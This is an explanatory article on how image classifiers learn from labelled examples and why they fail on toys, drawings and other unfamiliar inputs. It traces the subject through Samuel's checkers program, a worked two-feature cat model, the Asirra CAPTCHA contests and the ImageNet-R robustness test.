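# How image classifiers learn from examples, and why they fail on toy cats, drawings and printed pictures

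## How a program learns to recognise cats from labelled examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as cat, dog or truck. Nearly all classifiers now in use are built with machine learning, in which a programmer fits an adjustable formula to pictures already labelled with the right answer instead of writing rules to distinguish a cat from a dog. The same method produces programs that check chest X-rays for disease and school camera footage for guns, so its failures matter well beyond pet photographs. A classifier that does very well on pictures like its examples can give wrong answers with high confidence on pictures unlike them. The fitting process explains why, and a cat recogniser is simple enough to show that process from start to finish.

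### Why hand-written rules break

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford University's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a picture of 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. That makes 1,440,000 numbers, and no single one of them is enough to tell whether the picture shows a cat.

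To recognise cats with ordinary programming, a programmer has to describe what a cat looks like in terms of those numbers. She might start with the ears and tell the program to look for two triangles on top of a rounded shape. To find the outlines, she could use a method John Canny published in 1986 for detecting edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. But her rule would miss a cat asleep with its head under a paw, or a Scottish Fold, whose ears lie flat, and it would accept foxes and pairs of roof gables. Whiskers are even harder to use, because at normal distance a whisker is a pixel wide or less and vanishes against a pale wall, while dry grass in front of a dog produces similar thin, light lines. A rule about fur would have to cover black, white, ginger and striped coats, in sunshine and under a lamp, and would still miss a hairless sphynx cat and match rabbits, rugs and winter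 coats.

A programmer can write a procedure that sorts any list of numbers, but Li and colleagues say there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm" for recognising cats. They list several difficulties: every pixel changes when the camera moves, the light varies, the background may match the coat, a cat's body bends into almost any shape, cats differ from one another, and other objects may hide part of the cat. The lecture notes *Image Classification* give the example of a cat under a pillow with only its tail showing. A person recognises it at once from the context, but rules about ears and whiskers would not help. The programmer could add exceptions to every rule, but there would always be more to add.

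A program cannot reliably recognise cats by storing many cat pictures and comparing each new picture with them pixel by pixel, because closeness in raw pixels is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies. One has parts covered, another is tinted, and the third is shifted by a single pixel, which nobody would notice. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original.

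### Samuel's checkers program

The alternative dates from the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that got better at playing checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote its program.

Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a sum of terms, such as control of the centre or threats of capture, each multiplied by a weight that set its importance. Samuel supplied 38 candidate terms, of which the program used 16 at a time, but not the weights. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for a position with the score it obtained by looking further ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, terms that had pushed it up gained weight and terms that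 had pulled it down lost weight. In the first test series, all 16 weights started equal, and the play in the first seven games was, in Samuel's words, "extremely poor". By the end of 28 games, people were calling the program a better-than-average player, though Samuel thought its learning was erratic.

Samuel's paper does not contain the definition of machine learning that textbooks often credit to it, the "field of study that gives computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". The closest passage is his remark that programming computers to learn from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". Koza, in a tutorial on a method of automatic programming, marked a similar phrase as "attributed to" Samuel, and the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls the definition a paraphrase.

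The paraphrase also overstates what Samuel left to the machine. He programmed the rules of the game, the look-ahead and the candidate terms, and he fixed by hand the sign of the most important term, the advantage in pieces. He noted that with that sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. The program only chose among his terms and set their weights. In a 1962 essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), he described the general method, which is to test automatically how well the current weights perform and add "a mechanism for altering the weight assignment so as to maximise the performance".

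Today's image classifiers still follow that recipe, but they have a different starting point from Samuel's checkers program, which was highly organised and built for one task. They belong to the family he called the "Neural-Net Approach", which Samuel described as starting with random connections and shaping them by reward and punishment. He thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

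### From labelled pictures to weights

A labelled example is an input paired with an answer assigned to it. For a cat recogniser, the examples are a large collection of pictures, each labelled 1 if it shows a cat and 0 if it does not. The programmer fits the classifier to a set of these examples, called the training set. The labels are the only information anyone gives the program about which pictures count as cats, so whoever assigns them also decides borderline cases such as lion cubs, cartoons and toys.

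The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. To score a category, the simplest useful model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias, a number that shifts the total by the same amount for every picture. Li and colleagues work through a picture of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. Other weights give "dog" a score of 437.9, with "ship" in between. The classifier picks the category with the highest score, so it answers "dog". If the picture shows a cat, these weights are bad. The arithmetic is the same for pictures of a more realistic size, but there are more numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard practice collection with ten categories, each picture is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 numbers, so the model has 30,720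 weights and ten biases.

Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) uses a map to show the limits of a weighted sum. The map has two regions with an unknown border and a handful of points whose region is known. A single "neuron" computes a weighted sum of longitude and latitude, then applies a function that squeezes the result towards 0 or 1. It can only divide the map along a straight line, so it cannot trace a winding border. A neural network connects many neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. It can draw far more complicated borders, but it needs more examples. The same method works for pictures, with more dimensions. A grey picture of 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,500 numbers, and therefore a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Cat pictures occupy some complicated region of that space, and training is the search for that region's border.

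The search needs a measure of how wrong the current weights are. For a question with two answers, the program usually first turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2.5 becomes 0.92 and a score of −2.5 becomes 0.08. This number is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a cat. The formula doesn't guarantee that 92% of pictures with a confidence of 0.92 show cats, although people tend to read the number as a probability.

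A loss function then compares the classifier's confidence with the label. Usually, it takes the natural logarithm of the confidence given to the correct answer and drops the minus sign. A cat picture given a confidence of 0.92 for "cat" has a loss of 0.08, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, so confident mistakes add far more to the loss than uncertain ones. The model's loss is the average over the training set.

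Gradient descent is the standard method for lowering that average. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall as that weight increased. The list of these rates is the gradient. The computer then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the new weights. A number called the learning rate scales these changes. For the weighted sum with logistic confidence p and label y, each example contributes (p − y) times its input values to the gradient. An example therefore changes the weights very little when p is close to y, and much more when the prediction is badly wrong.

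With the logarithmic loss, the algorithm adjusts the weights after right answers as well as wrong ones, because a confidence of 0.92 is still below 1. Training therefore keeps raising confidence long after the program has stopped making errors on the training set. Quanta Magazine describes a slightly different process, in which the algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the neuron gives a wrong answer.

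### What improvement means, and how to test for it

A program improves from examples if fitting it to them raises its measured performance on a stated task, tested on inputs that were not among the examples. The test inputs must be new because it is easy to score well on the training set. A program that stores every training picture with its label, then labels any picture by finding the closest stored match, will score 100% on the training set because each picture's closest match is itself. The same program may be useless on new pictures.

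Before training begins, a programmer sets aside some labelled pictures, called the test set, and uses them only for measurement. CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Li and colleagues tell students to run a model on the test pictures only once, at the very end. Someone who tries forty versions of a model on the test set and keeps the best has partly picked a lucky version, and its score will overstate how well it does on new pictures. To choose between versions, the programmer uses another reserved set of pictures, the validation set. Samuel took a similar precaution with his checkers program. To measure it, he switched the learning off and compared the moves it rated highest with those that masters had made in recorded games.

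Most deployed classifiers do not keep learning while they are in use. The maker trains the model, freezes its weights and installs it. In Samuel's self-play experiments, one copy of his program, Alpha, changed its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights throughout a game. Most deployed classifiers resemble Beta. If one misclassifies a picture, it will give the same wrong answer for that picture until someone collects new labelled examples, trains again and replaces the old version.

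If a trained classifier that no longer changes gets 95% of 10,000 test pictures right, ordinary sampling statistics put its accuracy on further pictures within about half a percentage point of 95%, nineteen times in twenty. This estimate depends on the further pictures coming from the same distribution as the test pictures. A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input occurs in a source of data. Photographs from cat owners' phones, for instance, include many close-ups on sofas, a few cats on roofs at dusk and almost no woodcuts. The usual theory of learning assumes that training inputs, test inputs and the inputs met in use are all drawn independently from one distribution. Randomly splitting a single collection into a training set and a test set makes this true of those two sets, but nothing ensures that it is true of the pictures the classifier receives after installation.

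Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training examples and the inputs a classifier receives in use. In its mild form, only the proportions change. For example, a classifier that is right on 99% of daylight pictures and 80% of night pictures scores 97.1% on a test set with nine daylight pictures for every night picture. On a garden camera that takes nine night pictures for every daylight picture, it scores 81.9% with the same weights. The owner can predict the drop in this case because the test set contained enough night pictures to measure the 80%.

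The harder case is an out-of-distribution input, which is of a kind that the source of the training examples rarely or never produces. If the collection held no toys, the test set held none either, so there is no accuracy figure for toys to include in the sum. When the assumption no longer holds, the classifier may do very well or very badly on toys, and the test score is not evidence of which.

### Two features, worked in full

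A model with two inputs can show how a classifier that makes no mistakes on familiar pictures can still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones. Suppose earlier processing has reduced each picture to two numbers. The shape input, x1, is +1 for the outline of a cat and −1 for anything else. The texture input, x2, is +2 for fur and −2 for a smooth surface. Every cat in the training set is a real, furry cat, so its inputs are (+1, +2). Every other object in the set, such as a cup or a bicycle, is smooth and not cat-shaped, so its inputs are (−1, −2).

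The score is w1x1 + w2x2, and the logistic function turns it into a confidence. The model needs no bias term because, with as many cats as other objects, a bias that started at zero would stay there. Training starts with both weights at zero, so every picture has a score of 0 and a confidence of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.69.

The program now takes one step of gradient descent. For a cat, the confidence minus the label is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and multiplying this by the inputs (1, 2) gives (−0.5, −1). For another object, the difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and multiplying this by the inputs (−1, −2) also gives (−0.5, −1). The average over the training set is therefore (−0.5, −1). With a learning rate of 1, the program subtracts this average from the weights, which become (0.5, 1).

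A real cat now scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which gives a confidence of 0.92, and the other training objects get 0.08. After a single step, the program classifies every training picture correctly. It would also classify every picture in a test set from the same source correctly, since that source produces only the same two pairs.

The classifier now receives two pictures from outside the labelled examples. The first shows a smooth china or plastic toy cat, which has the shape but no fur, so its values are (+1, −2). Its score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.18 that it is a cat, so the classifier answers "not a cat". The second shows a sofa with a fur pattern, such as leopard print, and its values are (−1, +2). It scores 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.82, so the classifier answers "cat".

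More training on the same kinds of examples makes the classifier more confident in both errors. Every example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2), whatever their current values, because the only inputs are (+1, +2) and its mirror image. The steps get shorter as the confidences approach 1 and 0, but their direction stays the same. After 28 steps the weights are roughly (1, 2) and the average loss is less than 0.01. The classifier's confidence that the real cat is a cat is now 0.99, while its confidence for the toy has fallen to 0.05 and for the sofa has risen to 0.95. Adding a million more furry cats and smooth cups would not change these figures, provided the mix stayed the same.

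| Picture | Shape, texture | Weights (0.5, 1) | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (2.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cat | +1, +2 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Other training object | −1, −2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Smooth toy cat | +1, −2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Fur-patterned sofa | −1, +2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The last column shows a rule that uses only shape, which gradient descent did not find. On the training pictures its confidences match those of the weights (0.5, 1) exactly, so its loss is the same, yet it accepts the toy and rejects the sofa. The weights (0, 1.25), which ignore shape, fit the training set just as well, as do all of the infinitely many pairs for which w1 + 2w2 equals 2.5. Nothing in the training pictures distinguishes these pairs, because shape and fur always occur together there.

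The learning procedure and the choice of units together determined how the program classified the china cat, although nobody choosing a scale for fur would intend that effect. Texture ran from −2 to +2 and shape only from −1 to +1, so each step moved the texture weight twice as far. The larger weight then multiplied the larger input, so texture contributed four times as much to the score. If the programmer had recorded fur on a scale from −1 to +1, the weights after one step would have been (0.5, 0.5) and the output for the toy would have been exactly 0.50. On a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, the output would have been 0.59, and the program would have classified the toy as a cat.

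Samuel had noticed the same kind of gap in 1959. His program adjusted its weights so that a position's score would match the score found by looking ahead, on the reasoning that a better match meant better play. In a footnote, he pointed out that the program could achieve a perfect match by keeping only terms that never change and have no bearing on good play, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by forcing the piece-advantage term into the score by hand.

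In the cat example, the natural remedy is to add toy cats labelled "cat" and fur-patterned sofas labelled "not a cat", as many as there are original examples. The pushes on the texture weight then cancel, and the first step gives weights of (0.5, 0). Fewer would also work, but training would take more steps. If only one training picture in ten is such a toy or sofa, the first step gives (0.5, 0.8) and the toy is still misclassified, with a score of 0.25. But its loss is now part of the average, so further steps raise the score, which crosses 0.5 on the ninth. Adding more examples in which the features agree would not correct the error, however many there were. Someone does have to think of toys and sofas beforehand.

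Someone also has to decide what the toy's label should be. A buyer who wants an alarm for live cats in the larder may be happy with the china cat's score of 0.18. But the classifier can't reliably tell toys from animals. A plush cat with a furry surface has the same feature values as a real cat, (+1, +2), so it also scores 0.92. No choice of weights could separate the two using only these features.

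It is harder to see which rule a real network has learned. Real networks start from pixels rather than separate numbers for shape and fur, and their layers form their own features during training. Those features depend on millions of weights, and no one can tell from reading the weights whether a network relies mostly on texture. Far more rules also fit the training examples equally well. The number of possible grey pictures of 50 by 50 pixels with 256 shades has 6,021 digits, and any training set gives the answer for only a tiny fraction of them. To find out which rule a trained network uses, researchers have to show it pictures in which the candidate features point to different answers, as they have since done for shape and texture.

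Confidence doesn't help to identify such pictures. It measures how far an input lies to one side of the border, and an input can lie far from the border in a region where there were no training examples. For instance, a close-up of thick fur that fills the frame, with almost no outline and twice the usual texture reading, could have the feature values (0, +4). With weights (1, 2), the two-feature model gives it a score of 8 and a confidence of 0.9997, higher than for any real cat in the training set.

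## Telling cats from dogs, 2007 to 2013

In 2007, computers were so bad at recognising cats that Microsoft researchers built a website security test around that weakness. Seven years later, a program trained on labelled photographs could have passed the test almost nine times in ten. The test's history shows how quickly learning from examples exceeded experts' expectations, and which pictures the high scores were based on.

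### A test that only people could pass

A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website uses to keep out automated programs. Jeremy Elson, one of the Microsoft researchers, explained in The Spokesman-Review's *FIND THE FELINES* (2007) that without such tests, spammers' programs could sign up for thousands of accounts at free email services such as Hotmail. To pass most CAPTCHAs at the time, users had to read distorted letters and numbers.

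As an alternative, *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed showing the user 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asking which were cats. In the paper's trials, people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. If mistakes on different photographs are independent, this pass rate means people were wrong about roughly one photograph in 3,000.

The photographs came from Petfinder, a website that lists homeless animals for adoption. Petfinder let Microsoft use three million of them, and in return Asirra showed an "adopt me" link under each one. Animal shelters had already recorded whether each animal was a cat or a dog, so Microsoft didn't have to pay anyone to label the pictures.

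A program that guesses at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being right on each photograph, and so a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting all 12 right. The designers thought machine vision would do little better, because the photographs varied widely in background, angle, pose and lighting. According to a contest page quoted by Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, computer vision experts in an informal poll thought a classifier was unlikely to exceed about 60% accuracy per photograph without a major advance in the field. At 60%, the chance of passing is 0.6 to the power 12, or 1 in 459. The designers' own colour-based classifier was right 56.9% of the time.

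Elson and colleagues put a computer's chance much lower, at 1 in 54,000, "barring a major advance in machine vision". A blind guess on a single test would succeed more often than that, so the figure presumably reflects further safeguards, such as limits on repeated attempts.

### Golle's colours and textures

The 60% limit lasted a few months. In March 2008, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center posted a first version of a paper describing a classifier that correctly classified 82.7% of Asirra's photographs. The method, set out in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008), used support vector machines, a standard technique from the 1990s that looks for the border that leaves the widest gap between two categories. It needed no advance in machine vision.

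Golle first turned each photograph into a list of measurements, or features. Most of them recorded colour. The program divided the picture into a grid and the range of possible colours into bands of hue, saturation and brightness. Each feature then answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the top left cell contained at least one pixel of a particular dark orange. Golle used three versions of this scheme:

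| Grid | Colour bands | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 10 × 10 × 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 × 3 cells | 10 × 8 × 8 | 5,760 |
| 5 × 5 cells | 10 × 6 × 6 | 9,000 |

Together they make 15,760 colour features. Another 5,000 features recorded texture. Each measured how closely a tile of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from the photographs, matched the most similar patch of a new picture. A tile of striped fur, for example, would match some part of most tabby cats well. One support vector machine learned from the colours and another from the textures, and Golle combined their outputs.

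None of these features described an ear, a muzzle or a whisker. They didn't separate the animal from its surroundings either, since a green pixel counted the same whether it came from a lawn or a collar. If shelters photographed dogs outdoors more often than cats, green would have been evidence for "dog". It would also have been a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

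Golle had 13,000 labelled photographs from Asirra. According to a later account by a group at Oxford, the best result used 10,000 of them, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Anyone who wanted to attack the CAPTCHA could have built a similar collection, because a person can label a photograph of a pet in a second or two.

To pass, the program has to be right 12 times in a row. When the website picks its photographs at random, the chance of this is the accuracy per photograph raised to the power of 12. The rounded figure of 0.827 gives 10.2%, and Golle reports 10.3%. A program can keep trying after it fails, so at 10.3% it can open 1,000 email accounts in about 9,700 attempts. With the 60% classifier that the experts had in mind, it would need about 459,000.

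Asirra's designers had proposed two additions to the basic test, and Golle examined how each would fare against his classifier. He advised against the first, which gave partial credit to users who got most of the photographs right, because it weakened the test considerably. The second, a "token bucket" that restricted attempts, helped protect the test against such attacks. He thought that with suitable safeguards like this, Asirra could still offer a good balance between security and convenience.

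### Faces and fur in the Oxford pet photographs

The Oxford group went further by deciding in advance which parts of the animal to measure. In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues assembled the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which has 7,349 photographs of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. For each breed, they downloaded 2,000 to 2,500 candidates from pet owners' social networks, the photo-sharing site Flickr and Google's image search, and kept up to 200. They dropped pictures that were black and white or badly lit, showed the animal off-centre or in clothes, or repeated an animal already in the set. The most common problem was a wrong breed label, which the annotators corrected where they could.

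Cats and dogs are hard to find by their outlines because their bodies bend a lot. On a standard test of object detection, a leading method of the time scored 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs, compared with 54% for bicycles. Parkhi and colleagues therefore applied the same method only to the face, which changes shape less. The method represents a face as a main template joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller templates for details. Each template describes the directions of the edges in one area. The program moves the templates around the picture to find the arrangement that matches best without stretching the springs too far, then scores how good that arrangement is.

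They trained one such detector for cat faces and another for dog faces. A support vector machine then classified each photograph from just two numbers, the best cat-face score and the best dog-face score. It was right on 94.2% of the test pictures.

The method for analysing fur used a vocabulary of 4,000 small local patterns and counted how often each appeared in different parts of the picture. On its own, it was right 82.6% of the time when it used the picture as a whole, and 87.8% when it also used the positions of the head and body. Adding fur to the face scores raised accuracy only from 94.2% to about 95%, so the shape of the face supplied nearly all the useful information for telling cats from dogs. Fur mattered much more for telling breeds apart, which was far harder. The best fully automatic version chose the right breed from 37 options 56.7% of the time, compared with about 3% for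 guessing.

Parkhi and colleagues at Oxford also tested the face-based classifier on 24,990 of Asirra's photographs, without training it on any of them. Although these pictures came from a different source, its accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 92.9%. The group estimated that the classifier had a 42% chance of passing Asirra in a single attempt.

This test is a better measure of how a classifier handles new pictures than a random split of one collection, because the training and test photographs came from different sources. But the two sources were still quite similar. Both contained ordinary colour photographs of live cats and dogs, most taken to show the animal clearly.

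### Features learned from the pictures

Golle's program and the Oxford program both learned from labelled examples, but people chose what the programs measured. Training mainly set how much weight each measurement got, as in Samuel's checkers program. If the designers left out a useful measurement, training could not add it.

A deep network, which is a neural network with many layers, learns its features as well. The convolutional network became the standard kind for pictures, and it works by passing small filters over the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, and at each position the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter.

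A filter with only two weights, +1 and −1, moving along a row of pixels with values 200, 200, 40 and 40, gives 200 − 200 = 0, then 200 − 40 = 160, then 40 − 40 = 0. The output is large only where a bright area meets a dark one, so this filter detects an edge. In a hand-designed system a programmer would choose those two weights, but in a convolutional network they start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them along with all the others. The next layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner or a patch of stripes, and later layers combine those in turn.

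Researchers had been using convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s, but most of the field still preferred hand-designed features for photographs. That changed in 2012 with the annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Contestants had about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, and a program could make five guesses for each test picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with about 60 million weights. Its five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features.

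Many of the filters in the first layer of the Toronto network detected edges at various angles and patches of colour, much like the features engineers had been designing for decades. The network did better than earlier systems because it learned its later layers too, and learned from far more examples. Progress after that was fast. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress, cites a comparison on 1,500 ImageNet pictures in which GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with 5.1% for a trained human annotator.

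Parkhi and colleagues built the face and fur parts of their program separately, so they could run it with either part alone or with both. The Toronto network had no separate part for fur to switch off.

### The Kaggle contest

In 2013, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, turned Asirra's problem into a public challenge called Dogs vs. Cats. Contestants received 25,000 labelled photographs for training (PyImageSearch, *k nn classifier for image classification*, 2016), about three times as many as Golle's best classifier had learned from.

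The winner, Pierre Sermanet, got 98.9% of the test photographs right. He used a convolutional network that had already been trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog and several kinds of domestic cat. The network therefore already had features useful for recognizing animals, and Sermanet only had to use the Asirra photographs to adapt them to the simpler task of telling cats from dogs.

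The arithmetic for 12 photographs turns fairly modest gains in accuracy into very large gains for an attacker:

| Method | Accuracy per photograph | Chance of passing Asirra |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
| Experts' expected limit | 60% | 0.2% |
| Colour and texture features, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Face-shape features, 2012 | 92.9% | about 41% |
| Winning deep network, Kaggle contest | 98.9% | 88% |
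| People, 2007 | about 99.97% | 99.6% |

A CAPTCHA that lets in a program 88% of the time offers very little protection. The winning network still made about 11 mistakes in every 1,000 photographs, roughly 30 times as many as people made in Microsoft's trials.

### Google's cat unit

All of these classifiers depended on people to label pictures as cats or dogs. In 2012, Quoc Le, Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and colleagues at Google and Stanford tried to find out how much a network could learn without labels. They took 10 million still frames from YouTube videos, one from each video, and trained a network with about a billion connections on 1,000 computers for three days. Because there were no labels to compare with, they trained each stage of the network to produce outputs from which the computer could rebuild that stage's input, with only a few outputs active at a time.

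Afterwards, the researchers looked for single units, or artificial neurons, that responded to particular things. One responded strongly to cat faces. On a test set of cat faces and other pictures, it told the two apart with about 75% accuracy. Answering "not a cat" every time would have scored about 65%, because most of the pictures were of other things. News reports described the result as a computer teaching itself to recognise cats, which suggests a much better cat detector than this unit was.

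The researchers also needed labels to find the unit that tended to respond to cats, because nothing in the video frames connected it with the word "cat". They showed the network pictures that people had already sorted and checked which unit distinguished them best. They then had to train the network further on labelled ImageNet pictures to make it name objects.

### The photographs behind the 99%

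The Kaggle contest's test set contained 12,500 photographs, so the winning score has a sampling error of only about 0.2 percentage points either way. That score applies to further photographs from the same distribution, meaning pictures that shelters and rescue groups posted to find homes for live animals.

Every contestant also knew that each test picture showed either a cat or a dog. A classifier built for that contest can only answer "cat" or "dog", so it will call a rabbit or an empty sofa one or the other. Its score could not reflect such mistakes, because the contest wasn't designed to test for them.

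The same goes for renditions, which are likenesses that people make, such as toys, statues and drawings. Petfinder lists live animals for adoption, so renditions could have appeared in the training and test photographs only rarely and by accident. The Oxford result does not fill this gap, because it covers only a move from one collection of live pets to another.

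## Toys, statues and drawings in the ImageNet-R test

The people who built ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the deep networks of 2012 and 2013, told their annotators to leave out paintings and drawings. The ImageNet contest therefore didn't show how well a network handled a painted cat or a plush one. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) measured this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with ImageNet-R, a test of 30,000 renditions. A standard network misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of the renditions.

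### The photographs-only rule

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project found pictures for each category. The builders entered the category's names into several image search engines. An engine returns only a few hundred to a thousand pictures for a query, so they also tried longer queries, such as "whippet dog" for the category "whippet", and translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

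Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the results. Each worker saw a definition of the category and a set of candidate pictures, and picked out the ones that matched. Several workers judged each picture, which entered the collection only if a convincing majority voted for it. Fine distinctions needed more votes, so it might take five workers to confirm that a picture shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm that it shows a cat. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures, they found five labeling errors.

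The instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures with a lot of clutter or with part of the object hidden. But Hendrycks and colleagues quote them as specifying "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." This leaves it unclear whether toys and statues were allowed, since a photograph of a plush cat is still a photograph. Another project's instructions, reproduced in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), explicitly told workers looking for horses to answer "no" if all the horses were toys.

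Some renditions got into ImageNet anyway. The category "triceratops" has many, because the animal is extinct and can't be photographed alive. Renditions of animals that people can photograph were rare among the contest's training pictures.

### Collecting the renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues reversed the rule and looked only for renditions. They used 200 of the contest's 1,000 categories, partly because some things, such as strawberries, are much easier to find in art than others, such as radiators. They also wanted to avoid categories that people confuse, such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers. Removing most of these makes the labels more reliable and means that a wrong answer is usually a gross mistake.

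The tabby is the only domestic cat in ImageNet-R. The full ImageNet contest also has categories for tiger cats (striped domestic cats), Persians, Siamese and Egyptian cats. ImageNet-R also has five big cats (the lion, tiger, leopard, snow leopard and cheetah) and 31 breeds of dog.

Most of the pictures came from Flickr. The researchers searched for the name of a category combined with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "line drawing". A search for "lighthouse cartoon" also brings up pictures without a lighthouse, so Mechanical Turk workers selected the ones that showed one. Graduate students then checked the selection and removed pictures that had the wrong label or showed more than one category.

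They also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, a collection that Haohan Wang and colleagues published in 2019. They first removed mirror-image duplicates, all-black pictures and a faulty batch for "pirate ship". The finished test has an average of 150 renditions per category.

### From 7.9% to 63.9%

The main network in the study was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 25 million weights that many researchers used as a standard. After training on photographs from the ImageNet contest, it misclassified about one in 13 ordinary photographs from the 200 categories and nearly two in three renditions of the same things.

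ResNet-50 was still right 36.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 categories, so some of what it had learned from photographs carried over to drawings and toys. Its 63.9% error rate is an average over every kind of rendition and all 200 categories, so the rate for toy cats alone could be higher or lower.

People recognise such pictures easily. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju, in which people recognised line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs. Chimpanzees can recognise things in line drawings too. People can also recognise most of the pictures in ImageNet-R, because the researchers kept a picture only if the workers and then the students agreed on what it showed. The workers and students had an easier task than the network, though, because they knew the category in advance and only had to confirm it, while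 the network had to choose it from many.

### What reduced the errors

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways to improve on ResNet-50. The table gives the share of pictures that each version got wrong.

| Version | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With about ten times as many labelled photographs | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With speckle noise on the training pictures | 8.1% | 62.1% |
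| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% |
| With style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Still larger network (ResNeXt-101) with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% |

Speckle noise, AugMix, style transfer and DeepAugment are forms of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures while keeping their labels. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the picture, cutting the number of brightness levels so that smooth shading turns into flat patches, or inverting the brightest areas. Style transfer repaints each photograph in the style of an artwork.

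DeepAugment makes stranger changes. It passes each photograph through a network that produces pictures, such as one designed to compress or sharpen images, while randomly altering the network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting picture has odd colours and surfaces, but a person can still see what it shows. The researchers made two distorted copies of the training set this way, one with each network, and trained ResNet-50 on these and the originals. A variant whose network had random weights, and so had learned nothing, did about as well, with 57.6% errors on renditions.

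The two-feature cat classifier shows how distorted photographs can help a program classify toys it has never seen. Suppose the programmer adds a copy of every training picture with the texture removed, so that the texture input is 0 and the shape input stays the same. The originals still change the weights in the direction (1, 2), but the copies change only the shape weight. The first step of training now gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 1), and the confidence that the smooth toy is a cat is 0.38 instead of 0.18. As training continues, the program soon classifies the originals with high confidence, so they change the weights less and less. The copies keep raising the shape weight, because shape is the only feature left in them. On the nineteenth step, the confidence for the toy passes 0.5 and the program classifies it as a cat.

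More photographs don't have this effect. The extra ones in the study came from the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 categories and also excludes paintings and drawings. The cats in them still had fur, so a feature that worked on the first million photographs kept working. Training on them cut the error rate on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 7.0%, but on renditions by only 1.1 percentage points. A network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures did far better on renditions, but Instagram has plenty of artwork, so renditions were probably not new to it.

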